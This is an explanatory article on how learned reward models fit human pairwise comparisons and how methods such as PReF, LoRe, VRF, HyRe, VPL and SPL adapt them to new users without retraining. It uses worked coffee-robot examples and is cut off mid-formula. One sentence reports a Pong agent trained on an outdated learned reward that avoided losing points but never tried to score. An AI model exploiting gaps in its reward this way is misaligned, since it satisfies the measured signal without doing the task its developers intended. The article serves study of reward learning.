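# Adapting Learned Reward Models to New Human Preferences Without Retraining

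## What does a reward model learn from comparisons, and why can it stop fitting?

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements, that scores behaviour, such as a robot's path across a kitchen or a chatbot's answer to a question. Higher scores represent behaviour that people like better. Engineers who plan robot motion often use a cost function, which is the same function with its sign reversed, so the robot looks for the lowest value. The system that acts or writes is called the policy, and it is separate from the reward model.

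The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which a person says which of two options they prefer. People compare options more consistently than they score them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores from people who watched clips of simulated robots.

A model trained this way learns the preferences of the people who answered, in the situations they saw. It can rank the options wrongly for a different person or in a new situation, such as a kitchen with a laptop on the counter. Its developers can collect a large new set of comparisons and retrain the whole model, but this is slow and expensive, and five answers from a new user are far too few to retrain on. The alternative is to adapt the existing model at the moment of use, by giving it new information or changing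 a few of its parameters. Researchers in robotics and in language modelling have both worked on this, largely with the same mathematics.

### Origins

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) describes an early case of the problem in robotics, in which a Baxter robot learned to move groceries through a checkout. A good path depends on the user, the task and the surroundings. A glass of water should stay upright and away from electronics, a kitchen knife should stay away from people, and nobody can write down all such rules before knowing where the robot will work. The robot ranked candidate paths by a weighted sum of measurable properties. When the user clicked on a better path or pushed the arm into a better position, the robot shifted its weights towards the properties of the improved path.

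In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people only to choose between two driving trajectories. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-coded properties with a neural network and asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour, though no reward function existed for that behaviour. Language-model developers then adopted this method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with people comparing two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The method is still standard. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) describe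 the usual practice as fitting one reward model to the pooled choices of many, mostly anonymous, people and then optimising the policy against it.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. Two features describe each path, both on a scale from 0 to 1: speed, and clearance from the laptop. The reward is

reward = w1 × speed + w2 × clearance

where w1 and w2 are the user weights, the numbers that say how much one person cares about each feature. Path A is fast and passes close to the laptop: speed 0.9, clearance 0.2. Path B is slower and gives the laptop a wide berth: speed 0.5, clearance 0.8. The host, who wants coffee, has weights (2, 1). For the host A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8. The guest, who owns the laptop, has weights (1, 3), and for the guest A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.9.

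Scores of this kind are invisible. What the robot's makers can observe is a choice, and people do not choose the same way every time. The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It is older than computing: according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with the name "playing strengths" for the scores, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. For a reward r, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

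P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ applied to the margin r(A) − r(B). A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. The margin is 0.2 for the host, who picks A with probability 0.55, and −1.4 for the guest, who picks A with probability 0.20.

Training runs the formula backwards. For each recorded comparison the loss is

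loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and the training procedure looks for the reward function with the smallest total. If the robot holds the host's weights and somebody chooses A, the loss is 0.60; if they choose B, it is 0.80. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences, and in the cup example one can do a step by hand. The gradient moves the weights by the outcome (1 if the person chose A, 0 if B) minus the predicted probability, times the difference in features between A and B, which is (0.4, −0.6). Let the guest choose B once. With a step size of 1 the weights go from (2, 1) to (1.78, 1.33), and the predicted probability of A drops from 0.55 to 0.48. A single answer has turned the prediction round, which is encouraging if the guest meant it and unfortunate if it was a slip.

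In a large reward model, a neural network replaces the two hand-coded features, but the formula and the loss stay the same. When engineers write the features themselves, as was common in robotics, those features limit what the model can learn. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that they must be expressive enough to capture what the person wants. For example, a robot that measures only speed and clearance will never learn that someone dislikes noise.

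### Only differences count

Adding 10 to the score of every path leaves all margins, and therefore all choice probabilities, unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether the 10 is there. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the score as unique only up to a constant shift. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing their learned rewards to a mean of zero. For a language model, raters compare answers to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for every prompt would not change the loss.

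A reward model's score doesn't by itself show whether a response is good. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only where the training comparisons connect the options. If raters compared poems only with poems and code only with code, a poem's 3 can't be compared with a program's 2. Similarly, the guest's 2.9 for path B and the host's 2.0 for path A don't show that the guest would be happier than the host. It makes sense to test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher reward to the option the person chose, where random guessing would get 50%.

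The scale of the differences does carry information. Doubling the host's weights to (4, 2) leaves the ranking of paths unchanged but raises the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.60. Larger weights therefore describe someone who chooses more predictably. Comparisons can determine the scale only because Bradley–Terry fixes the amount of randomness in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons no longer determine the scale once a model also learns how noisy each judgement is.

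Too few comparisons create a different kind of ambiguity. The choice between A and B depends only on 0.4 × w1 − 0.6 × w2, so the weights (5, 3) give exactly the same margin as (2, 1). Comparing other pairs of paths can distinguish these weights. Whether the extra comparisons are worthwhile depends on how the reward model will be used, because many parameter settings lead to the same behaviour, as Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) generalises this idea by grouping reward functions that the data cannot tell apart, then checking whether the intended use can tolerate the differences within a group. For example, adding an unknown constant to every score doesn't change which path is best, but it can change which paths are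 rejected by a rule that requires a score of at least 1.

### One model for many people

Now suppose two equally large groups answer the same question. One group cares only about speed and has a margin of +2 between A and B, so its members choose A 88% of the time. The other cares only about clearance and has a margin of −2, so its members choose A 12% of the time. Overall, A wins half of the comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss yields the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between distributions). For a single pair, the reward can match the observed probabilities exactly, so the learned margin here is 0, which corresponds to choosing A half the time.

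That fitted margin matches neither group, because both have a strong view and the model rates the paths as equal. Its average loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as giving each path a 50% chance every time, while a separate model for each group would reach 0.37. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. One user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the shared model gives both answers nearly equal rewards. The data would look identical if everyone were indifferent. Only repeated answers from the same person, or some other signal about who is answering, can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, and such data are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*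 (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites an early data set from LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. It contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

When the groups are unequal in size, the fitted model favors the larger group's preference. If 80% of people have a margin of +2 and 20% have −2, path A takes 73% of the comparisons and the fitted margin is about +1. The model therefore understates the majority's preference and ranks this pair wrongly for the minority. According to *PAFO* (2026), a reward model trained directly on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences, and part of its proposed remedy is to train further on the minority group's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers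 are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most customers slightly but greatly harms the few who need the aid.

A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons may not recover even the average preference. Suppose seven people in ten mildly prefer A, with a margin of +1, and three in ten strongly prefer B, with a margin of −4. The average margin is −0.5, which favours B, but A wins just under 52% of the comparisons, so the fitted margin is slightly positive. This happens because the logistic function flattens at the ends, so a strong preference affects the win rate little more than a firm one. Aiyer and Shao make the general point that average win probability and average utility can favour different options, and Echenique and colleagues add that even unlimited data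 does not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the pooled fit instead computes a voting rule called Borda count.

Echenique's team and Aiyer's team both try to correct the estimate of the average preference, the first with response times and the second with repeated questions. That is the right goal for someone who must publish a single ranking of chatbots, but it doesn't help the robot in the kitchen. When the two groups' margins are +2 and −2, the true average is also 0, and even a perfect estimate of it would serve neither group.

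Pooling comparisons from different people does more harm the more their preferences differ, and sometimes they differ little. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* notes that driving experiments by Sadigh and colleagues produced similar reward functions across participants. Someone building a driving robot might reasonably start from a shared model and make only small adjustments for each user.

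### Why a model stops fitting

The most obvious reason a reward model stops fitting is that it is used for a new person, such as the guest. The model has the right features and the situation is familiar, but the weights are wrong for that person.

A reward model can also stop fitting the same person when the context changes. The host who favours speed may want the cup kept far from the laptop when it is full and open, but not care when it is empty. If the reward has no input for how full the cup is, training averages over full and empty cups just as it averages over people. Jain and colleagues built some context into their features by giving every object a list of properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid, electronic). A laptop, for example, was fragile and electronic, so a robot could learn how to move liquids around electronics in general.

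Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) observe in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that one person's criteria may also shift with experience or new goals. After a spill, the host may move from (2, 1) to weights near the guest's. The comparisons the host answered before the spill were accurate at the time, but they now pull the estimate toward the old weights.

A new task may need features that the old one did not. If the robot carries a knife, distance from people matters, and no choice of w1 and w2 can express that. Sometimes the change is less visible. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and the learned reward captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided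 losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

These causes need different remedies, but they look much the same: someone chooses B when the model predicted A. That choice may also be no sign of a poor fit, since the model predicts that the host will choose B 45% of the time.

### What "without retraining" means

Methods for adapting a reward model differ in how much of it they change, and it helps to place them on a scale.

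The smallest change is in-context adaptation, which keeps all weights fixed and changes only the input. The model receives a description of the user or a few of their past comparisons along with the options to score. Sun and colleagues study this with a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that reads a person's earlier choices and predicts the next one.

The next group of methods fits a few coefficients. Lee and colleagues write the reward for user u as a weighted sum, r_u = w_u · φ, where φ contains K reward functions that all users share and w_u contains that user's K weights. In the cup example, adapting the reward means changing the weights from (2, 1) to (1, 3) while measuring speed and clearance as before.

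A more extensive method updates a small set of the network's own weights, such as an adapter, a small add-on that engineers train separately for each user. This can change both what the model measures and how much each measurement counts. Suppose the guest thinks a path high above the laptop is dangerous, but the robot's clearance feature scores higher paths as safer. Reweighting speed and clearance can't fix this in every case, but changing the clearance function could.

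In full retraining, the most extensive option, developers train all or most of the weights again on new preference data. Sun and colleagues object that this takes too much computation and requires collecting more data each time an unfamiliar group of users appears.

The boundaries between these approaches are not entirely sharp. Lee and colleagues' method gives each new user their own coefficients, but an encoder network computes them in a single pass, so nothing is fitted at the time of use. An adapter still needs training, but less of it. Even methods that work "without retraining" depend on earlier training. The transformer that takes past choices as input and the shared reward functions are both trained beforehand, at length, on data from many people, and the rewards available to a new user depend on what that training covered.

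Changing the reward may also not be enough, because the policy is a separate system and may need its own update. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) lists reward inference and policy optimisation as distinct phases of the training loop. Jain and colleagues' robot sampled a set of paths and ranked them by the current score, so new weights took effect at the next ranking. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the policy was a second neural network, which had to learn from the new rewards through further practice. Language-model developers can either train the policy again or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. A robot that ranks paths will take path B on its next trip if it is given the guest's weights, but a robot whose policy learned from the host's weights will keep taking path A until someone trains it further.

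## Can a few numbers capture a new person's preferences?

In the coffee robot's reward model, two numbers hold everything specific to one person. Many adaptation methods share this structure, with the reward for user u and option x given by

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x)

where φ(x) lists the K shared feature values, w_u lists the user's K weights, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. At deployment the system fits only w_u, which has anywhere from two entries to a few dozen.

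With φ fixed, the margin between two options depends linearly on the weights, so fitting them is ordinary logistic regression. There are few unknowns, and the loss has no poor local minima. Whether the fitted weights describe the person depends on how many questions the person has answered and on what φ measures.

### Putting probabilities on the weights

According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot given hand-coded features in advance learns which of them matter to the person. It keeps a probability distribution over the features' weights and updates it after each comparison, demonstration or physical correction.

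Suppose the coffee robot serves someone new and considers only two possibilities. With probability 0.8 the person is like the host, with weights (2, 1), and with probability 0.2 like the guest, with weights (1, 3). The person picks the slow path B over the fast path A. Someone like the host does this with probability 0.45 and someone like the guest with probability 0.80. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching one of these and rescales the results to add up to 1:

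P(like the guest, given B) = (0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.31

Each further choice of B multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 1.8. The probability rises to 0.44 after two such answers, 0.59 after three and about 0.82 after five. These figures treat the answers as independent, which overstates the evidence if the robot asks about the same two paths five times. A first answer of A would have lowered the probability from 0.20 to 0.08.

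The distribution over weights affects what the robot does. A robot that adopts the likelier weights takes path A until the third answer for B, while one that maximises expected reward takes path B from the start. Someone like the host loses only 0.2 when the robot takes B, and someone like the guest loses 1.4 when it takes A. With starting probabilities of 0.8 for the host's weights and 0.2 for the guest's, the expected loss is 0.16 for B and 0.28 for A. A single best guess at the weights ignores this difference in losses. The calculation depends on the reward scale, and therefore on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

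### Learning the shared functions

Nobody has a list of measurements that separates good essays from bad ones the way speed and clearance separate paths, so language-model researchers learn φ as well, using a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs K scores instead of one. Three groups published this design in March and April 2025. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) calls its version PReF. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong et al., 2025) takes its name from "low-rank reward modeling". Google DeepMind's *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) calls its version the reward-feature model.

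The idea comes from recommender systems, which use a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds the user's reward for the item, and most cells are empty. If people's tastes have enough in common, every row is a mixture of a few basic rows, and a handful of known entries is enough to work out the mixture for a new user. In the kitchen example, the host's and guest's rewards can be the two basic rows. For someone exactly halfway between them, the margin between paths A and B is −0.6, the average of their margins of 0.2 and −1.4. The same averaging works for any other pair of paths.

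A film catalogue is fixed, but a language model keeps producing new answers, so Bose and colleagues compute the basic rewards from the text itself. An existing reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a single trained layer turns those into the K basic rewards.

Training fits the shared functions and all training users' weights together, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over everybody's comparisons. This is harder than fitting one user, because the two sets of unknowns multiply each other. If one shared function doubles and everyone's weight on it halves, every reward stays the same. The joint loss also has many local minima. Shenfeld and colleagues start by applying a singular value decomposition to the raw table of who chose what. This is a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two narrow ones. They then refine both parts on the comparisons,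 penalising large user weights. Without the decomposition, their results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users.

Different mixtures of functions fit the data equally well, so a learned function doesn't necessarily correspond to anything people have a name for. But when Shenfeld's team asked GPT-4 to describe each function from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched traits the team had built into its simulated users.

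The training data also have to record who made each choice. When raters are evenly split over long answers, for example, pooling their comparisons does little to train the network to represent length. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model trained on pooled comparisons and refitted only its last layer to each new user, using ten comparisons. The refitted model did no better than the unadapted one. With features learned from data that identified each rater, the same ten comparisons gave a pairwise accuracy of around 70%.

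Barreto's team also asks how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. They prove a bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss over the whole population. However many questions each rater answers, the bound approaches zero only as the number of raters grows, shrinking roughly with the inverse square root of that number. For a given number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a new rater. In practice, a rater who answers only once reveals very little about their own weights, so the result is better read as a reason to recruit many raters than as a rule to ask each one a single question.

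PReF, by contrast, needs several people to judge the same pair of answers. PRISM, a data set of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, lacks this overlap. Shenfeld's team therefore used language models to simulate the users, with 50 judgements per prompt.

### Fitting the newcomer's weights

Once the shared functions are frozen, the methods differ mainly in which weights they allow. In LoRe the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a new user's reward function is always a blend of the basic rewards. In PReF and in Barreto's model the weights can be any numbers, though PReF keeps its penalty on large ones.

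Suppose the basic rewards are again the host's and the guest's, and the newcomer cares about speed and not at all about clearance, with weights (2, 0). Only 1.2 times the host's reward minus 0.4 times the guest's gives these weights. PReF permits this combination, but LoRe doesn't and would treat the newcomer as the host. LoRe's restriction also puts everyone on a common scale, so it can't easily represent one user choosing much more predictably than another with the same tastes. But the restriction does keep the blend from becoming extreme after three odd answers. PReF relies on its penalty to prevent that, and it also picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Other researchers train the starting values of the weights so that a short fit gives better results.

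All three methods produce a single best estimate of the weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues object that such an estimate looks equally certain for a user with 19 consistent comparisons and a user with three. Their 2026 method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), instead uses a probability distribution, somewhat like the robot's. An encoder network turns each comparison into a bell curve over a space of preferences. VRF multiplies the user's curves together, so narrower curves count for more and the result narrows as comparisons accumulate. Each shared reward function also has a bell curve in this space, and the closer it is to the user's curve, the more weight the function gets for that user. This takes about 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

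VRF also makes cautious predictions when the shared functions disagree. Suppose a user has weight 0.75 on a function that gives answer A a margin of +2 over answer B, and 0.25 on one that gives it −2. The average margin is 1, and the plain Bradley–Terry formula would give A a probability of 0.73. VRF also computes the weighted variance of the margins, here 3, and divides the average margin by √(1 + 3π/8), which lowers the probability to 0.66. For a user with all their weight on one function, the variance is zero and the prediction doesn't change. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual choice rates was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for a single shared model. However, the method doesn't cleanly separate users with little data from users with varied preferences. One PRISM user with ten comparisons spread over five styles also received a fairly high uncertainty score,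 and more comparisons from that person may not lower it much.

### How much the weights improve prediction

Bose's team tested LoRe on three data sets. For PersonalLLM, they simulated 1,000 new users and gave the model nine comparisons from each. For TL;DR, in which paid raters chose between summaries of Reddit posts, they used 20 new raters with 50 comparisons each. For PRISM, they used 643 new users with about four comparisons each. Lee, Kweon and their co-authors later reran LoRe on the same three sources with a different underlying language model. The table gives pairwise accuracy on new users, in per cent. The PersonalLLM row shows the setting with the most diverse users, and the TL;DR row shows the setting with 150 comparisons from each training rater.

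| Data | Bose and colleagues: one shared model | Bose and colleagues: LoRe | Lee, Kweon and colleagues: one shared model | Lee, Kweon and colleagues: LoRe | Lee, Kweon and colleagues: VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 86.4 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
| TL;DR (real raters) | 64.3 | 66.7 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM (real users) | 61.0 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

The two teams report fairly similar results for the shared model on PRISM but disagree about what LoRe adds to it. Bose's team found a gain of ten points from about four answers per person, while the later run found a small loss. PReF did even worse in the later run, scoring 81.1% on PersonalLLM. The choice of language model may explain part of the disagreement, because the first team kept its text representation frozen and the second trained all of a much smaller network. Each team also had its own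 method to promote. Until a third party reproduces the ten-point gain, it is safer to expect a gain of one or two points for real people.

The simulated results are also less convincing because the users fit the assumption r_u = w_u · φ by construction. The PersonalLLM users are weighted sums of ten existing reward models. In the main experiment by Barreto's team, each of the 500 new users liked or disliked 13 computed properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model adapted well to these users from 30 comparisons, and with enough features it lost almost nothing when tastes became more diverse. A test closer to practice used existing reward models as the users. Given 50 comparisons from a reward model not used in training, the method matched or beat the unadapted model in most cases.

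Shenfeld's team then tested PReF with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to fit their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The shared functions came entirely from simulated users with traits such as a taste for long or short answers, so it is encouraging that they worked for real people at all. But no volunteer saw answers optimised for a single reward shared by all users, so some of the preference for personalised answers may come from traits that most volunteers liked, which would need no user weights.

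Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, also challenge the need to fit weights from comparisons. They train a small network to pick the best of many candidate answers, using the language model's internal representation of the user's history. They report that it matches personalised reward models such as PReF and LoRe without any labelled comparisons. They measure performance by word overlap with text the user wrote, which rewards imitating the user's style. People can prefer to read a style different from the one they write in, so the result is most convincing for tasks like drafting a user's emails.

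### Weighting known people or known models

The two-hypothesis calculation in the kitchen example suggests another approach that doesn't need good features. Each hypothesis can be a real person who has already answered many questions, and the newcomer's numbers then measure how much the newcomer resembles each of these people.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, built such a system for app screens that a language model designs on request. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of screens, and any two of them agreed on only 62% of the pairs. For a new user, the system starts by giving all the earlier users equal weight. After each answer, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each earlier user's weight by the probability that they would have given the same answer. To compare two new screens, the system finds the 100 most similar pairs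 in its records and averages the earlier users' judgments on them, giving more weight to those who resemble the new user.

In the test, each of the 20 users took a turn as the new user. Accuracy was 61.12% before the new user had answered anything and 62.05% after eight comparisons. A general-purpose scorer of screen designs reached 56.46%, so most of the improvement over it came from good data about other people, and less than one point came from the new user's own answers.

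In a live study with 12 new users, screens the system picked won 60% of their match-ups, compared with 51% for screens picked by a language model that had read the user's written description of their tastes. The study had no condition with equal weights on all earlier users, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the personal weights.

Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe) represents a new person as a weighted mix of models rather than of known people. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attach 100 small scoring heads to one reward model. All the heads train on the same pooled comparisons, and a fixed random network added to each one keeps them from converging on the same function. Given a few comparisons from the target user or task, HyRe weights each head by e^(−number of mistakes), so a head with one mistake counts about 7.4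 times as much as a head with three. Counting mistakes is cruder than using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, but it is less sensitive to a single odd answer, which can nearly eliminate a good head under the probabilistic loss. On one test set with ten comparisons, accuracy was 71% with mistake counts and 62% with the probabilistic loss.

On RewardBench, a collection of test sets in which the better answer is known, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one comparison per test set, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers would have scored 93.1%, so ten comparisons achieved only part of the possible improvement.

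HyRe's heads learn from pooled data with no record of who chose what. Its results seem to contradict the finding that features learned this way are useless for adaptation, but the experiments measure different things. HyRe's test sets mostly differ in kind of task, such as reasoning, chat or refusing dangerous requests, while the users in the experiments by Barreto's team differed in taste and often wanted opposite things from the same answer. A hundred varied heads may well cover differences between tasks but miss differences in taste. For anyone who wants to adapt to individuals, rater identities are worth recording during collection, because this takes almost no extra effort and they can't be recovered later.

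### Preferences that no weights can express

The coffee robot can't learn that someone dislikes noise, because a loud path and a quiet path with the same speed and clearance have identical feature lists. The margin between them is 0 for every choice of weights, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the quiet path stays at 0.5 even after a thousand answers. The preference lies outside the span of the features, which is the set of rewards that weighted sums of them can produce.

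A preference can also fall outside the span of the shared functions even when they measure the right quantity. Suppose a model's only feature is the length of an answer, and a reader prefers 200 words to either 100 or 300. A positive weight ranks 300 words first, a negative weight ranks 100 first, and no weight ranks 200 first. To represent this preference, the model would need another shared function, such as one that peaks near 200 words.

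Learned functions make such gaps rarer but don't close them, because they cover only what the training users' choices revealed. Adding more functions widens the span, but each one adds a weight to fit from the same few answers. With 40 comparisons per user, Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six functions. Barreto's team points out that developers can add hand-written features, such as one for factual accuracy, to the learned ones. Lee, Williams and colleagues state that reweighting HyRe's heads cannot recover a target outside their span. When they reweighted the heads towards harmless answers, accuracy on comparisons about harmlessness rose from 51% to 58%, while a model fully fine-tuned for that purpose reached 73%.

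A gap like this is hard to detect from the fitted weights. Suppose path B is also the quieter of the two original paths, and someone who hates noise picks it five times. The robot still assigns a probability of 0.82 to the hypothesis that the person worries about the laptop, because the probabilities of its two hypotheses must add up to 1. On the next trip, it may take a loud detour around the laptop when a quiet direct path is available.

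## Can a reward model read preferences from its input?

No weight on length can represent the reader who likes 200-word answers best, but the reward can use the personal number differently. Suppose the reward is −|length − z|, where z is the personal number, in this case the reader's preferred length. With z = 200, a 200-word answer scores 0, and answers of 100 or 300 words each score −100. A reader who likes short answers might have z = 80. A neural network that takes the option and z as inputs can learn a rule like this from data, so nobody needs to write it by hand.

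The system still needs a value of z for each new person, and a network can learn to infer that too. During training on many users, the network receives some of a user's comparisons and predicts the same user's choices in others. It can then infer z for a new person from their feedback history in one forward pass, without changing any weights.

### Turning the history into a vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) call their version of this idea VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Here z is a latent vector, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. An encoder network processes each past comparison separately, then combines the results into a bell curve for every entry of z. The reward model takes the option to score and a value of z drawn from these curves. This lets z affect the score in any way the network can learn,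 whereas VRF uses similar curves only to set the weights on shared reward functions.

Training maximises

E[log P(chosen over rejected | z)] − β × KL(q(z | history) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-probability of the user's choices, averaged over draws of z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's curves, q, and bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied by a penalty weight β. For one entry with mean m and variance v, the divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). A mean of 1 with a variance of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.60, and a mean of 0 with a variance of 1 gives 0. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to give each training user a code that fits their answers but is meaningless for other users.

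Like the methods with shared reward functions, VPL needs data that show which comparisons came from the same person, but no description of that person. Poddar's team tested VPL with simulated users. In one task, a household robot put objects away, and some users wanted them sorted by function and others by material. Models trained on pooled comparisons could not identify which rule applied, while VPL could usually infer it from the user's history. Rewards for different values of z had very different scales, which made it harder to train one policy for all users. In two of the tasks, the team therefore also tried replacing each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others, which lies between 0 and 1.

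The language experiments with VPL used simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. One type of user always chose the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and the experiments kept only the pairs on which the two types disagreed. A shared reward model based on GPT-2 reached a pairwise accuracy of 50%, and VPL reached 75%. With four types of user, the shared model reached 53% and VPL 61%.

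### When the vector carries no information

VPL did much worse in a later test. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it with newer Llama models on data with the same four types. VPL reached 57.0% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for a shared model of the same size. The encoder had given every user practically the same bell curves, a failure known as posterior collapse.

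The two teams' accuracies are not directly comparable. With two types of user, Kim and Kim's shared model reached 62%, while the shared model in the earlier paper reached 50%. If two equally common types disagreed on every pair, no shared model could beat 50%, so the later version of the data probably includes many pairs on which the two types agree.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes of the collapse. Compressing varied texts into one vector is hard, so z is unreliable early in training. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, so it can reduce its loss without z by learning what most users like. Once z has no influence on the score, describing users accurately doesn't reduce that loss, and the penalty pushes the encoder's curves towards the standard ones. A smaller penalty doesn't reliably help. With two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest of the three values of β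 that Kim and Kim tried, but not at the middle one.

Their repair, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), uses an imaginary opposite of each user. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in all of the host's comparisons makes them describe somebody who likes slow paths close to the laptop, with weights (−2, −1) instead of (2, 1). When a system fits user weights by logistic regression, reversing every answer reverses the sign of every weight. VPL's objective doesn't force an encoder to behave this way. On a simple data set about pets, Kim and Kim found that the swap reversed the signs of the means of a working encoder's curves but not the variances, while in a collapsed encoder neither changed.

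SPL adds this pattern to the training loss:

guidance loss = ½(1 + cos(m, m′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(v, v′))

Here m and v are the vectors of means and log-variances for the real user, m′ and v′ are the corresponding vectors for the opposite user, and η balances the two terms. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore 1 if reversing the answers leaves m unchanged, and 0 if it changes m from (0.8, −0.5) to (−0.8, 0.5).

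SPL makes two further changes to how it uses the vector z. First, it reshapes the bell curves into more flexible distributions, using half the difference between the encoder's outputs for the two users to shift z and half their sum to stretch it. This separates information about which options the user chose from background information that doesn't depend on those choices. Second, SPL adjusts how strongly z affects the score for each user.

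SPL didn't collapse in any of the settings Kim and Kim tested, and it took less than 2% more computing time than VPL. With four types of user, it reached about 62% accuracy, a gain of five points, but with two types it gained about one point. The two-type results also show that a vector can vary between users without being useful. At the middle value of β, about nine tenths of the entries in VPL's vector varied from user to user, but its accuracy was still within 0.2 points of the shared model's.

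All these users were simulated, and in the UltraFeedback data each followed a single criterion. The mirror rule may also suit some preferences better than others. The opposite of the 200-word reader prefers both 100 and 300 words to 200, and no value of z in −|length − z| gives that ranking. A network trained with SPL would need another formula to represent this preference, even if no real user has it.

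### Placing the comparisons in the input

A latent vector must hold everything about a person that could matter for later scores. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO, 2023) avoids this bottleneck by giving a transformer the examples themselves. During training, GPO randomly splits each group's preferences into examples the transformer receives and targets it must predict. The order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions. After training on many groups, the transformer can predict a new group's preferences from a few examples, and these predictions can guide a separate language model.

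In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) put the comparisons into a language model's input as ordinary text. In their method, variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), the input lists past comparisons, called demonstrations, each with its prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. It ends with a new prompt and one answer to score. The model outputs a utility u and a confidence s for that answer.

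To compare answers w and l, ICRM combines their outputs:

μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1

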